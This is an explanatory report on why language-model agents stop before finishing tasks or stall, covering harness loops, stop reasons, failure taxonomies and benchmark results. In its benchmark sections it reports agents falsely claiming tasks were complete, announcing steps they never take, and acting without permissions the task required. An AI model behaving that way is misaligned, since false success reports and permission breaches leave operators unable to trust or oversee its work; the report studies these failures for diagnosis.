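# Agents that halt or stall before finishing tasks: causes and safety handling

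## How an agent's run continues and how it ends

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. The tools might search files, run commands, edit code or move a robot's arm. People give these agents jobs that take minutes or hours, and sometimes leave them unwatched. Some runs end with the job unfinished, often just after the agent has written what it will do next. Others stay open for hours while nothing gets done.

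A language model produces one response and then does nothing until other software prompts it for another, so it cannot work for hours on its own. Whether a run continues depends on that software and on what the model puts in each response.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It keeps a record of the conversation, which begins with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The harness sends all of this to the model, which returns text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request. In the calendar assistant from Anthropic's *Tutorial*, it contains the tool's name (`create_calendar_event`), an identifier and the details of the event. The model cannot create the event itself, so the harness creates it, adds the result to the conversation under the same identifier, and sends the whole conversation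 back for the next response.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each request in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeats the previous one in full and appends the latest tool call and its result. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can process at once (its context window), Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, explains that each pass through the loop is exactly one request to the model, and that the harness makes no hidden requests to plan the work or check whether it is complete. The agent therefore tests its own work only if the model calls for a test.

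Bolin uses "turn" for everything the model does between a user's message and the return of control to the user, and a single turn in Codex can contain hundreds of tool calls. GitHub, and Anthropic in the documentation for its Agent SDK (a kit for building agents on the Claude Code harness), use the word for a single pass through the loop. Anyone who sets a turn limit needs to know which meaning applies. In Anthropic's example, a repair takes four passes: the agent runs the tests, reads the files, edits and retests, then reports. Setting `max_turns=2` would stop that run before the agent edited anything.

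### Ending by default and ending by a finish tool

Something has to break the cycle. The usual rule is that a response without a tool call ends the run:

```
conversation = [instructions, user's request]
repeat:
    response = ask_model(conversation, tools)
    add response to conversation
    if response contains no tool call:
        return response.text        # the run ends here
    for each tool call in response:
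        add run_tool(tool call) to conversation
```

The loop in Anthropic's tutorial is similar. It repeats `while response.stop_reason == "tool_use"`, where the stop reason is a label that the model's provider attaches to each response to record why generation ended. In either version, the run ends by default at the first response that contains no tool call, even if that response doesn't state that the task is complete.

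Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 agent frameworks (ready-made harnesses for developers) and found that 13 let a signal from the model decide whether to continue. By their classification, six of the 13 look for the absence of a tool call, three for a call to a dedicated finish tool and two for an agreed marker in the text; the documentation of the other two leaves the signal unclear. The researchers chose the 17 for coverage rather than by sampling, so the counts show common practice, not market share. They also read the source code of five harnesses that ship inside products, including Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands, and all five check for tool calls. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the same convention to robots. A response with no tool call ends the physical task, and its text serves as the report on how the task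 went.

The alternative is to give the model a tool whose only purpose is to end the run. Hugging Face's smolagents has one named `final_answer`, and the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) returns its result when the model requests an action named `finish`. If the harness accepts no other ending, a text-only response does not end the run, so the designer has to choose what happens next.

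Copilot's harness uses both rules. It emits `session.idle` whenever the loop ends, and a separate event, `session.task_complete`, only if the model has explicitly marked the task as done. GitHub describes the idle event as mechanical, meaning that the loop has stopped and the agent can take another message. In interactive use, nothing further happens. In autopilot mode, used for unattended work, the harness checks whether the model has marked the task complete and, if not, adds a message telling it to keep working. Other designs also combine the rules. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can end a run with a completion tool, but its harness also accepts a text-only response as implicit completion, provided that no errors are outstanding and no items remain on the agent's to-do list.

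A finish tool keeps a run from ending just because the model wrote a sentence instead of a tool call, but the model can still call the finish tool too early if it is wrong about its own progress. Wang and colleagues show a run from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which the agent had to bring a connection up to at least 200 Mbps. The model called `done()` even though the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the harness ended the run.

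Many harnesses add a hard limit under either rule. SuperCoder, the coding agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), stops when the model sends text without a tool call, when it has used its allotted passes, or when 30 minutes have elapsed. Home Assistant allows ten rounds of tool calls, and OpenHands allows 500. These limits prevent endless runs, but a run that reaches one may be nearly finished or far from done.

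### What a stop reason tells the operator

Providers choose their own names for stop reasons. The labels below come from Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and cover the four cases an operator will see most often.

| Label | What happened | What the operator still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model finished its response and requested no further tool | Whether the task is done: a result, a question and a promise all get this label |
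| `tool_use` | The model requested a tool and is waiting for the result | Whether the call brings the task any closer to completion |
| `max_tokens` | The response hit the length limit in the request, perhaps halfway through a tool call | What the model would have written or requested next |
| `refusal` | The model declined to respond, or a safety classifier blocked the response | Whether the block was a false alarm, and what state the earlier steps left behind |

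A response can also fill the whole context window, which Anthropic labels separately. A failed request, such as one that exceeds a rate limit, returns an error code and no stop reason.

A response labeled `end_turn` can be empty. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens (the small units of text that models produce) with no content, typically just after a tool result. A harness that ends by default then closes the run without a message explaining why.

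The choice between the two versions of the default rule also affects truncated responses. If a response hits the token limit in the middle of a tool call, Anthropic advises repeating the request with a higher limit. A loop that continues only on `tool_use` will instead exit and return the fragment. In one of Anthropic's short code samples, the branch that catches every other label has the comment "Final response". The sample is meant to show the basic pattern, and the same page tells developers to handle each label separately. If developers copy the sample as it is, their code will return truncated responses and refusals as if they were answers.

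A stop reason describes a single response, so harnesses report a separate result for the whole run. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a run that reaches its turn limit returns `error_max_turns` along with the stop reason of the last response before the limit, which Anthropic notes may be `end_turn` or `tool_use`. An operator who logs only the stop reason could easily mistake a run that hit its limit for one that ended naturally.

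### A bug fix that stops before its tests

For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop apply the same discount twice. The harness ends runs by default.

1. The model requests a search of the code for the word "discount". The stop reason is `tool_use`, so the harness runs the search and returns the matching lines.
2. The model requests an edit that removes a duplicated line. The stop reason is `tool_use` again. The harness changes the file and returns a confirmation.
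3. The model writes: "I've removed the duplicate discount. I'll now run the tests." The response contains no tool call, and the stop reason is `end_turn`. The harness prints the text and ends the run.

No test has run, and none is about to, because the response has ended and the harness will not send another request. The sentence gives the false impression that something is under way in the background.

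In Anthropic's four-pass example, mentioned above, the agent does finish the task. It edits a file, reruns the tests, sees them pass and closes with "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Like the last response of the unfinished run, this one is text without a tool call and would carry `end_turn`. The two endings differ in what the text means and in whether any tests ran, but the loop in the pseudocode above checks neither, so it treats them the same way.

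Harnesses add to the problem by giving this ending names that suggest success. Wang and colleagues found in the OpenHands source code that a text-only response sets a run's status to `FINISHED`, which the code defines as having completed the current task. A separate status, `STUCK`, exists for agents that cannot proceed, but a text-only response does not trigger it. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, the documentation of another framework, describes the end of a turn as "the normal successful termination". The Agent SDK would return the discount run with the result `success`, since the loop ended without hitting a limit or an error. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the Codex process ends when the task is complete or the user cancels it, but Bolin notes that the closing message may also be a follow-up question to the user.

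Endings like the one in step 3 occur with current models. Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, that during complex unattended work the model sometimes describes its next step ("Next, I'll …") instead of taking it, or asks permission for something the original request already covered. The guide gives no rate. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *Agents yield plans instead of answers* opens with a similar complaint about responses that begin "I will now".

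Wang and colleagues measured a broader event, in which an agent speaks at a point that calls for action. They ran eight models on 12 simulated two-step tasks, six times each, and judged success by the state of the simulated environment. Under the default rule, a response without a tool call passed control to a simulated user who had nothing to add. The agents completed 53.8% of these runs. In 45.5%, they spoke when they should have acted, a share that ranged from about 17% to 64% across models. The count does not separate announcements from unnecessary questions, the tasks were short and artificial, and some of the models, such as GPT-4.1, are old. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often current coding agents stop this way, but it does show that the default rule can end a large share of runs early when the user cannot help.

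In a chat, the person can usually restart a run that has stopped early. A developer reads "I'll now run the tests", sees that no tests ran, and types "continue". The harness adds that word to the conversation and calls the model again, and this time the model will probably make the tool call. The interruption takes a few seconds. Anthropic's guide treats this as acceptable for pair programming, where someone is following along anyway.

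If the developer starts the same run at 11 p.m. and goes home, the third response arrives at 11:04 and nobody types anything until nine the next morning. The agent loses nearly ten hours in which it could have worked, and an untested edit sits in the shop's code all night. If another job was waiting for the run to end, it may already have used that edit. The cause may not be obvious from the log either. For instance, Copilot's harness does not save its idle event to disk. It saves the completion event, but in interactive mode the model may skip that event even when it has finished the work.

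The discount run is a case of premature termination because it ended before the task was complete, although the agent could have continued. The test command was available, and no limit or missing permission blocked the agent. The run is also a stop on a statement of intent, because the agent announced a step in its last message but made no tool call to carry it out.

Change one detail and the failure becomes a stall. Say the model does request the tests, but the test program asks "Overwrite old results? (y/n)" and waits for a keypress. The harness waits for the program. The run is still nominally active at nine in the morning, with no final message and no stop reason for anyone to read, and it has made no progress since four minutes past eleven. A stall can be busy as well, as when an agent reads the same file over and over. (Wang and colleagues use "stall" differently, for the sessions in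 their experiment that returned to a user with nothing to add. Those sessions had handed back control, so they are closer to the discount run.)

A pause is a deliberate halt with a stated condition for resuming, though from outside a paused run can look just like a stalled one. The developer might have told the harness to hold the run after the edit until a colleague approved the change. Codex has a mode for long tasks that includes a pause control, and OpenAI suggests pausing before the machine loses its connection and resuming afterwards.

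The harness also has to distinguish a pause from the end of a run. When Claude uses tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as web search, the service halts after ten rounds by default and returns the stop reason `pause_turn`. The run resumes only if the harness sends the response back unchanged. A harness that treats every stop reason except `tool_use` as the end won't do this, so the run ends prematurely.

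## Telling one kind of stop from another

An operator who finds a stopped run has to decide whether to restart it, repair something first or leave it alone. The stop reason alone isn't enough to decide, but the operator can distinguish most cases by answering five questions from the log and from the files or systems the agent was working on.

### Five questions about a stopped run

1. Did the run end, or is it still open? The harness normally records a result when its loop exits. If the log has no result and the process is still alive, the run is open. It is a pause if someone set a condition for resuming. Otherwise it is a stall if the task has not moved forward for much longer than the current step should take. New log entries do not rule out a stall. If the process died without recording a result, it crashed.
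2. Who ended it? It could have been the model, the harness, the provider or a person who canceled the run.
3. Was the task complete? This takes a completion check, meaning a test of whether the work is done that does not rely on the agent's own statement. For the online shop, the developer could run the tests and try a discounted purchase.
4. Could the agent have continued? A missing password or a refused permission may have left it with nothing useful to do. If the task was incomplete and the agent could have gone on, the run is a premature termination.
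5. Did the last message promise work? If it announced a step and no tool call followed, the premature termination is a stop on a statement of intent.

The completion check should come before interpreting the last message, because an agent may close a finished job with "I'll leave the old version in place as a backup", which sounds like a promise of more work. Only the state of the code distinguishes that ending from the one in the discount run.

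Suppose the developer's log ended in one of these ways:

| End of the log | What the developer finds | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` after "I'll now run the tests" | The tests have not run | Stop on a statement of intent |
| `end_turn` after "Fixed, all tests pass" | Two tests fail | Premature termination with a false claim of success |
| `end_turn` after "I need the password for the test database" | The agent had no way to get the password | Blocked, with a request for help |
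| `error_max_turns` after a successful test run | The bug is gone and the tests pass | Complete, but stopped by a limit before the report |
| Test command started at 11:04, nothing since | The test program is waiting for a keypress | Stall |

Software can answer the first two questions by reading event names and stop reasons. The others take more work, and a transcript alone is a poor basis for judging whether the task was complete. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight combinations of harness and model each attempt 100 research tasks, from the first idea to a written report. Experts labeled the failures in 50 of the 800 runs, and the researchers compared two automated judges against those labels. A model that read only the transcript, in a single call, found 63.5% of the labeled failures. A judge agent that could also open the code, data and logs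 found 80.7%. The second judge also had a detailed rubric, so file access may explain only part of the difference. Still, some failures don't show in what the agent wrote, such as when a report describes a method the code never ran.

It is harder still to tell whether the agent could have continued, because the log cannot show what would have happened next. The operator can test this by restarting a copy of the run from the same state, cut off from live systems, with the message "continue". If the copy runs the tests, the original could probably have run them too. If several copies stop at the same place, the operator should look for an obstacle that the agent did not mention.

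A count of stops on a statement of intent should include only those where the agent commits to a particular step in its last message, such as "I'll now run the tests." An agent that writes "You may want to run the tests" is leaving the step to the user, and one that writes "Shall I run the tests?" is asking for permission.

### How published taxonomies divide the cases

Researchers have drawn up several lists of the ways agents fail, and most include early stops. The definition of an early stop varies between lists, so counts made with different lists cannot be compared directly.

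Many later papers borrow from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, who studied systems in which several language-model agents work together. The October 2025 revision covers 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven frameworks. Three of its 14 categories concern the relation between what an agent does and when it stops:

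- Premature termination means ending before the agents have exchanged the necessary information or met the objectives. It makes up 6.2% of the failures.
- Unaware of termination conditions makes up 12.4%. The name could suggest an early stop, but the category covers agents that carry on because they do not recognize that they should stop.
- Reasoning-action mismatch makes up 13.2%. The agent does something other than what its stated reasoning calls for.

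These percentages are shares of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. The totals for the taxonomy's three main groups (44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%) add up to 100%, so a figure of 6.2% does not mean that 6.2% of runs ended early. The models were the GPT-4 series and others from around the time of Claude 3.7. Several generations have replaced them since, so the percentages are best read as describing multi-agent systems in 2025.

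They also appear without that date. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper about agents that investigate faults in computer systems, uses MAST to classify its own runs and gives rates of 12.4%, 13.2% and 6.2% "across our trajectories". These are almost certainly the figures of Cemri and colleagues, because a different set of runs is very unlikely to match all three to a tenth of a percentage point. A reader who took them as a second measurement would wrongly think the original result had been confirmed. *Maat* (2026), which maps its own safeguards onto MAST, leaves out the frequencies of individual categories because the latest revision of MAST differs from the percentages in the paper's earlier drafts. Anyone who quotes a MAST percentage should therefore take it from the original and name the revision.

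MAST assumes that agents share a workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that each hold private information. Its nearest match for premature termination is "filing with a request outstanding", in which an agent submits its result while still waiting for another agent's answer. The last message of such a run could look complete, so the operator would have to match requests against replies to find the unanswered request.

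*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and gives a broader list of 36 kinds of exception, grouped by the part of the system where each arises. It puts "Stopping Too Early" under task flow, in both the planning and execution phases, an exceeded token limit under the model, and an unavailable tool under tools. This grouping helps with repairs because it directs the operator to a component. It also means that one stopped run can need two entries, because exceeding the token limit may be what made the agent stop too early.

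The most exact definition is a formal test by Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*. Their diagnostic tool, AgentScope, turns the log into a graph of steps and checks it for ten kinds of failure. In slightly simplified notation, the test for an early stop is:

```
premature termination = NOT goalMet(last output, end requirements)
```

AgentScope takes the end requirements from the first step with an instruction about how the task should end, and adds any required format, such as an answer with a stated level of confidence. A language model then checks whether the last output meets those requirements. If it does not, AgentScope classifies the run as a premature termination.

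The discount run fails this test, as it should. But an agent that lacks a password and correctly reports that it cannot continue would also fail, because the formula doesn't account for whether the agent could have continued. An agent that writes "all tests pass" without running them might satisfy the formula, since `goalMet` checks the last output, not the shop's code. The formula therefore tests for missing output, and an operator still has to check for obstacles and false claims.

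The three schemes line up roughly as follows:

| What happened | Cemri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run ended before the task was complete | Premature termination | Stopping Too Early | Premature Termination |
| The agent carried on after the task was complete | Unaware of termination conditions | No separate type | Termination Miss |
| The agent repeated itself without progress | Step repetition | Circular or Invalid Reasoning | Step Loop |
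| The agent's action did not match its reasoning | Reasoning-action mismatch | No separate type | Action Mismatch |

A run that ends with the agent saying what it will do next belongs in two rows of this table. The discount run is a premature termination, and it is also a reasoning-action mismatch because the agent wrote that it would run the tests and then did not.

Because of this overlap, we can't work out from the MAST percentages how common such stops are. If the annotators gave every such stop both labels, the stops could make up at most 6.2% of recorded failures, which is the share labeled premature termination. If they gave each stop only one label, the stops could be spread across both categories and make up as much as 19.4%. In either case the share could be as low as zero, because each category contains other kinds of failure. Adding the two percentages would count every stop with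 both labels twice. Cemri and colleagues found that other categories also overlap in practice, with correlations as high as 0.63 between some pairs.

AgentScope has the same ambiguity. The instructions for its mismatch check list "missing_action" as a possible finding, so a broken promise should qualify. But the formal version compares an action with the reasoning step just before it, and a promise at the end of a run has no later action to compare. Read literally, the formula could miss the case that the instructions describe. AgentScope also lists candidate failures and picks the one that best explains the bad outcome, so it would put the discount run under a single heading.

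Operators can fix this most simply in their own records by storing the answers to the five questions in separate fields and assigning categories afterwards. The discount run would be recorded as ended, stopped by the model, incomplete, able to continue, and with a promise in the last message. Anyone could then count premature terminations, broken promises, or runs with both without rereading the logs.

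Asking separate questions also helps automated classification. Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope on 303 originally successful runs, after inserting one failure into each. A language model given the whole log and the list of categories named the right category in about 18% to 21% of cases. AgentScope, which runs a separate check for each kind of failure, did so in about 42% to 46%, so it still misclassified more than half of the runs. It found the exact step at which the failure occurred in roughly 30% of cases. Because the inserted failures were spread almost evenly over the ten categories, the data set does not show how often each occurs in ordinary use.

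### Reaching the goal and declaring it reached

Most benchmarks give an agent a single success score that combines whether it changed the world as the task required and whether it correctly recognized that it had. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that scores the two separately.

The agents worked in simulated homes. At each step, an agent received one image from its own point of view and could move, look around, interact with an object or send a report. It received no feedback on whether an action had worked. Each of the 1,000 episodes had a step limit, and the agent was supposed to end the episode with a report, such as "success" for a completed task or "on" for the state of a lamp. Software compared the report with the true state of the simulation, which the agent could not see.

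This gives two scores. World completion, W, is 1 if the simulated home satisfies the goal at the end of the episode. Benchmark success, B, is 1 only if W is 1, the agent's last action is a report and the report matches the true state. The difference, W − B, is the share of episodes in which the agent achieved the goal but did not close the task correctly. If the task is to turn on a lamp, there are four main outcomes:

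| Is the lamp on? | What the agent does | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Reports success | Verified success |
| Yes | Keeps acting until its steps run out | Post-attainment drift |
| No | Reports success | Unsupported commitment |
| No | Never reports success | Missed execution |

Models that were about equally good at the physical task differed widely in how often they also reported correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1%. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 39.9% but did both in only 17.4%. An ordinary benchmark would have ranked InternVL3.5-38B far lower without showing that its main weakness was recognizing or reporting success.

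InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of these it ran out of steps without sending a report. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were attempts to move around. In a log, these episodes would look like failures that hit a limit, although the work was done. An operator should therefore also run the completion check on runs that hit a limit before raising the limit or restarting the work.

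Other models made the opposite mistake. GPT-5.4 sent a report that contradicted the true state in 54.0% of episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did so in 69.9%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress toward the goal. The models may have misread the images or used the report as a general way to end the episode, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

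The gap between W and B can mislead on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 made many false reports, yet its gap was only 4.1 percentage points, compared with InternVL's 22.5. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the goal in just 25.2% of episodes, so it had few successes to lose through bad reporting. Operators who track this gap should also track false claims.

Better task performance does not necessarily fix either problem. In a second experiment, the researchers told each agent after every action whether it had been too far from the object or whether something had blocked its path. Doubao gained about 12 points on both scores. Claude Sonnet 4 reported success less readily but did not become much better at recognizing it. Its rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of episodes with no report rose by 8.5 points and its benchmark success rose by less than one point.

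VIGIL's figures probably do not transfer to coding agents, which usually get an explicit result from each tool call, including error messages and test results. VIGIL withheld such signals on purpose. Requiring agents to send a report may also have produced false claims that a plain stop command would not have. The method transfers more easily, since a harness can store the result of a completion check separately from the agent's claim and flag every run in which they disagree.

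### How often agents stop with work open

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) gives the clearest count of early finishes. Its agents handled the administrative side of medical care for simulated patients. In one case, an agent had to find out which insurer would pay for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. The researchers built 47 such cases from real ones and ran each three times with each of 14 models, 1,974 runs in total. An agent could take up to 150 actions and ended the case by calling a tool named `finish`. Software checked the outcomes, rather than another language model.

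In 1,053 runs, the agent did not achieve everything the case required. In 744 of these (71%), it called `finish` while required work was still open. Only 219 runs reached the action limit. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had carried out at least one operation before stopping.

Most of the 744 runs probably count as premature terminations. Before including a case, the researchers confirmed that at least one permitted route led to every required outcome, so the agents generally still had something useful to try. In some runs, an irreversible mistake or a missed deadline may have closed that route.

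These agents seem to have stopped for a different reason than the agent in the discount run. When the researchers gave two of the models a verified route, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Both models could carry out the steps once they were given them. The message "continue" would probably be enough to restart the discount run, but it may do little for an agent that quits because it has not identified whom to call next.

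Models also differed in whether they stopped early or ran out of actions. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the action limit, while another model, Inkling, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. A higher limit might help Inkling but would not help Gemini.

Reviewers also read the final summaries without knowing which model had written them or how the run had gone. They found 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of those claims (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5's clear claims were right 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately on which summaries made a clear claim (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and others settled the disputes. The 32% is therefore approximate, although the check of whether each case was complete did not depend on the reviewers.

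There were 744 early finishes but only 233 false claims of success, so at least two-thirds of the agents that finished early did not clearly claim success. They wrote something more guarded or mixed finished work with open items. A harness that treats every call to a finish tool as a claim of completion would misread these runs. An operator could recover some of them by reading the summary and listing the items the agent described as open.

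The number of completed runs also depends on how completion is defined. Of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 broke a rule on the way, most often by acting without a permission the case required. A check of only the final result would have passed all 921.

False claims make up a much smaller share of failures in some settings than in others. Advani, cited by Vasudevan and colleagues, found that false claims accounted for 45% to 48% of failures in the parts of τ²-bench where only the agent could change the environment, but 3% in the part where the simulated user could change it too. A rate from one benchmark is therefore a weak guide to the rate in another system.

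None of these studies reports how often agents stop right after saying what they will do next. BABA-Bench counts deliberate calls to a finish tool, and the broader count by Wang and colleagues does not separate out these stops. Operators who want their own rate will have to count these stops in their logs.

### How a small risk grows over a long run

A fault that is rare at each step can still interrupt most long runs. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of stopping wrongly at any given step, where a step is one response from the model. The chance that it gets through a step is 0.995. For a run of 200 steps, the chance of getting through all of them is:

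0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.367

Only about 37% of such runs would go uninterrupted. The figures for other risks and lengths follow from the same formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk per step and n is the number of steps:

| Risk per step | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% |

Runs of this length are ordinary. The research agents studied by Fei and colleagues took 92.3 steps on average. If each step carried a 0.5% risk of interruption, about 63% of 92-step runs would go uninterrupted. The 0.5% is an illustration, and no study cited here has measured it.

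The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk in every run, regardless of what happened before. Real agents may well be more likely to stop at certain moments, such as after finishing part of a task. Uneven risk alone changes little. If a 200-step run had ten such moments, with a 10% risk at each and none elsewhere, the chance of finishing would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Differences between runs matter more. Suppose half of an operator's runs carry no risk and the other half carry 1% per step. The average is still 0.5%, but now all of the safe runs and 13% of the risky ones get through 200 steps, or about 57% overall. The contrast between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Inkling suggests that models differ in this way, and tasks probably do too. An operator who applies the formula to an average over mixed runs will therefore tend to overestimate the number of interrupted runs. Calculating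 the rate separately for each model and type of task is safer.

An agent that stops wrongly can still finish its task if someone restarts it from where it stopped. If the chance of a wrong stop is 0.5% at each step, a 200-step run needs one restart on average.

For 95% of 200-step runs to finish without a wrong stop, the risk per step would have to fall to about 0.026%, or one wrong stop in 3,900 steps. A handful of successful runs cannot establish a rate that low. Even if the runs are independent, an operator would need to see 59 in a row without a wrong stop to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

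## Why a model describes the next step and stops

A language model writes its response one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Some tokens are markers that users never see, including one that ends the model's turn. After "I'll now run the tests", the model can begin a tool call or produce that end marker. Its training makes both plausible, so one copy of a run can call the tool while an identical copy stops.

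### The fork between a tool call and the end of the turn

The choice is easiest to see in gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's documentation of the models' response format lists one marker for a response that ends with a tool call and another for a response that is finished. Generation stops at either marker, but the harness has a tool to run only if the model called one. A third marker ends a single message and lets the model begin another in the same response. If the model uses this marker after "I'll now run the tests", it can still call the tool.

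Each message also has a label, which OpenAI calls a channel. The model puts its reasoning in the `analysis` channel, most tool calls in `commentary` and its answer to the user in `final`. It can also use `commentary` for a preamble, a short note about the tools it is about to call. Because the label comes before the text, whether the model continues or stops may be largely decided before it writes the sentence. If it has labeled "I'll now run the tests" as commentary, a tool call would normally follow, but if it has labeled the sentence as a final answer, the turn would normally end there, and the promise to run the tests may do little to prevent that.

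Some formats use one end marker for different situations. According to Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, the same end-of-turn marker is used for a direct chat reply and for the end of a series of tool calls. Unless the developer adds a particular line to the instructions, the model also ends a custom tool call with that marker, so the harness has to recognize the call from its text.

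With a downloadable model, an operator can directly read the probabilities that it will continue or stop after announcing the next step. GPT-6.2, a current OpenAI model, doesn't report these probabilities, so the operator has to estimate them by repeating the run. If 3 of 50 runs stop after the announcement, the estimated probability of stopping is 6%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 1% to 17%.

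Developers describe the failure as uncommon. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* covers it under the heading "Rare cases of early stopping", and the guide to Fable 5.1 says it happens "sometimes". OpenAI writes that its models "may" or "can" behave this way. None of these guides gives a rate or makes clear whether "rare" means per session or per step, and a stop that is rare per step can still interrupt most long runs.

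### Prompts that ask for plans and progress notes

OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) gives the most specific warning about a cause. It told developers to remove any request for preambles, because such a request would lead the model to stop before completing the task. GPT-5-Codex did not write preambles, and separate software summarized its work for the user.

OpenAI didn't explain why the request had this effect. One likely reason is that the model had not learned to write a note and then continue working. It could comply only by writing an ordinary message to the user, which ends the turn.

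OpenAI's later changes fit this explanation. The *Codex Prompting Guide* extends the warning to upfront plans and status updates, but says developers can ask for updates from GPT-5.3-Codex and later models. OpenAI introduced a `phase` field with GPT-5.3-Codex, partly to prevent early stopping. The field marks each of the model's messages as commentary or as the final answer. The harness has to send these labels back with the rest of the conversation, and OpenAI warns that performance can drop significantly if it doesn't.

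This is fairly good evidence about the older Codex models, because OpenAI could test different prompts on its own models, repeated the warning, and changed its interface to deal with the problem. But it published no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The warning does not apply to every model. Claude Fable 5.1 writes few updates during long work, so Anthropic suggests a prompt for developers who want more, for example in pair programming. The prompt asks the model to announce what it is about to do and to post brief updates, and Anthropic does not warn that this causes early stops. Anthropic also separates notes from answers, as OpenAI does, and returns the model's short notes between tool calls in their own type of block.

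Frequent updates could add to the risk even in a model that handles them well, because the turn might end at each one. OpenAI tuned GPT-5.3-Codex to post an update every one to three steps, and at least every six, so a 90-step run would contain between 15 and 90 updates. If, for illustration, 1% of updates ended the turn, about 14% of runs with 15 updates would stop early, compared with about 60% of runs with 90.

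### Requests that leave the next step open

Sometimes the agent stops because it isn't clear what the user wants. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the Astra version of that model may then propose a next step and wait for confirmation. Similarly, Anthropic writes in its guide to the Claude 4.5 models of 2025 that a user who asks "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if the user wanted the model to make the changes.

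The developer of the online shop might have written, "Can you look into why the discount applies twice?" That could be a request for an explanation, a repair, or a repair with tests. An agent that explains the cause and asks whether to fix it has interpreted the request reasonably, but it will do no further work overnight until the developer replies.

Unclear intent explains why an agent stops after a question or proposal better than it explains why one stops after saying it will act. An agent that writes "I could run the tests next" may be unsure whether the developer wants them run, while one that writes "I'll now run the tests" has apparently settled that already. Operators need to distinguish asking from committing to count these stops, and the distinction also helps them find the cause. If most stopped runs end in questions, the wording of the request is a good place to start.

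An instruction to proceed without asking can reduce these stops, but Anthropic notes that its version of this instruction can also make Fable 5.1 less likely to ask when a request is ambiguous.

### Long sessions and needless requests for permission

Anthropic's guide to Fable 5, like the guide to Fable 5.1, describes a model that occasionally promises an action without taking it or asks for permission it doesn't need. But the Fable 5 guide describes this as happening deep in long sessions. Anthropic doesn't explain why long sessions have this effect.

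A model may be more likely to stop in a long session because the session contains more announcements of next steps and more finished subtasks, which are natural places to report to a user. The fuller context window may also contribute. An engineer at Anthropic who built a harness for coding runs of several hours writes that models tend to lose coherence on lengthy tasks as the window fills.

The risk at each step may also not rise at all. Only long sessions have late steps, so their logs will include some late stops even if the risk is constant. An operator can check by dividing the number of wrong stops at each stage by the number of runs that reached it. Suppose 100 runs start and 10 of them stop wrongly in the first 100 steps. If 9 of the remaining 90 do so in the next 100 steps, the risk is still 10%, but if 27 do, it has tripled to 30%.

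The needless requests for permission are a better clue to why the model stops. Anthropic's suggested instructions for Fable 5.1 begin by telling the model that it is working autonomously and the user is not watching and cannot answer questions. Anthropic reports that this opening accounts for much of the effect of the full instructions. The model therefore seems to often behave as if someone were there to reply, and to stop less often once told otherwise. The instructions also tell it to carry out any step it has promised, so this result does not isolate the opening's effect on broken promises.

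In early 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported a severe case in the thread *Agents executing a plan say they will do something then don't*. The user had the agent write a plan of about 20 steps and then carry it out. Around step 5, the agent began to reply that it was working on the step, then end its message without doing anything. When the user asked for the next step, the agent sent more messages like this. The user also read the agent's visible reasoning, which was about how to tell the user that work would happen.

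In *LLM failling to call edit file tool*, another Cursor user complains of having to ask three or more times before an agent makes the edits it has announced. By contrast, Anthropic writes that "continue" is enough to restart Fable 5. People rarely post about runs that went well, so the Cursor threads cannot show how common either outcome is, but they do suggest that a restart sometimes fails. This may be because the conversation by then contains several turns that end right after a promise, and the model continues the pattern.

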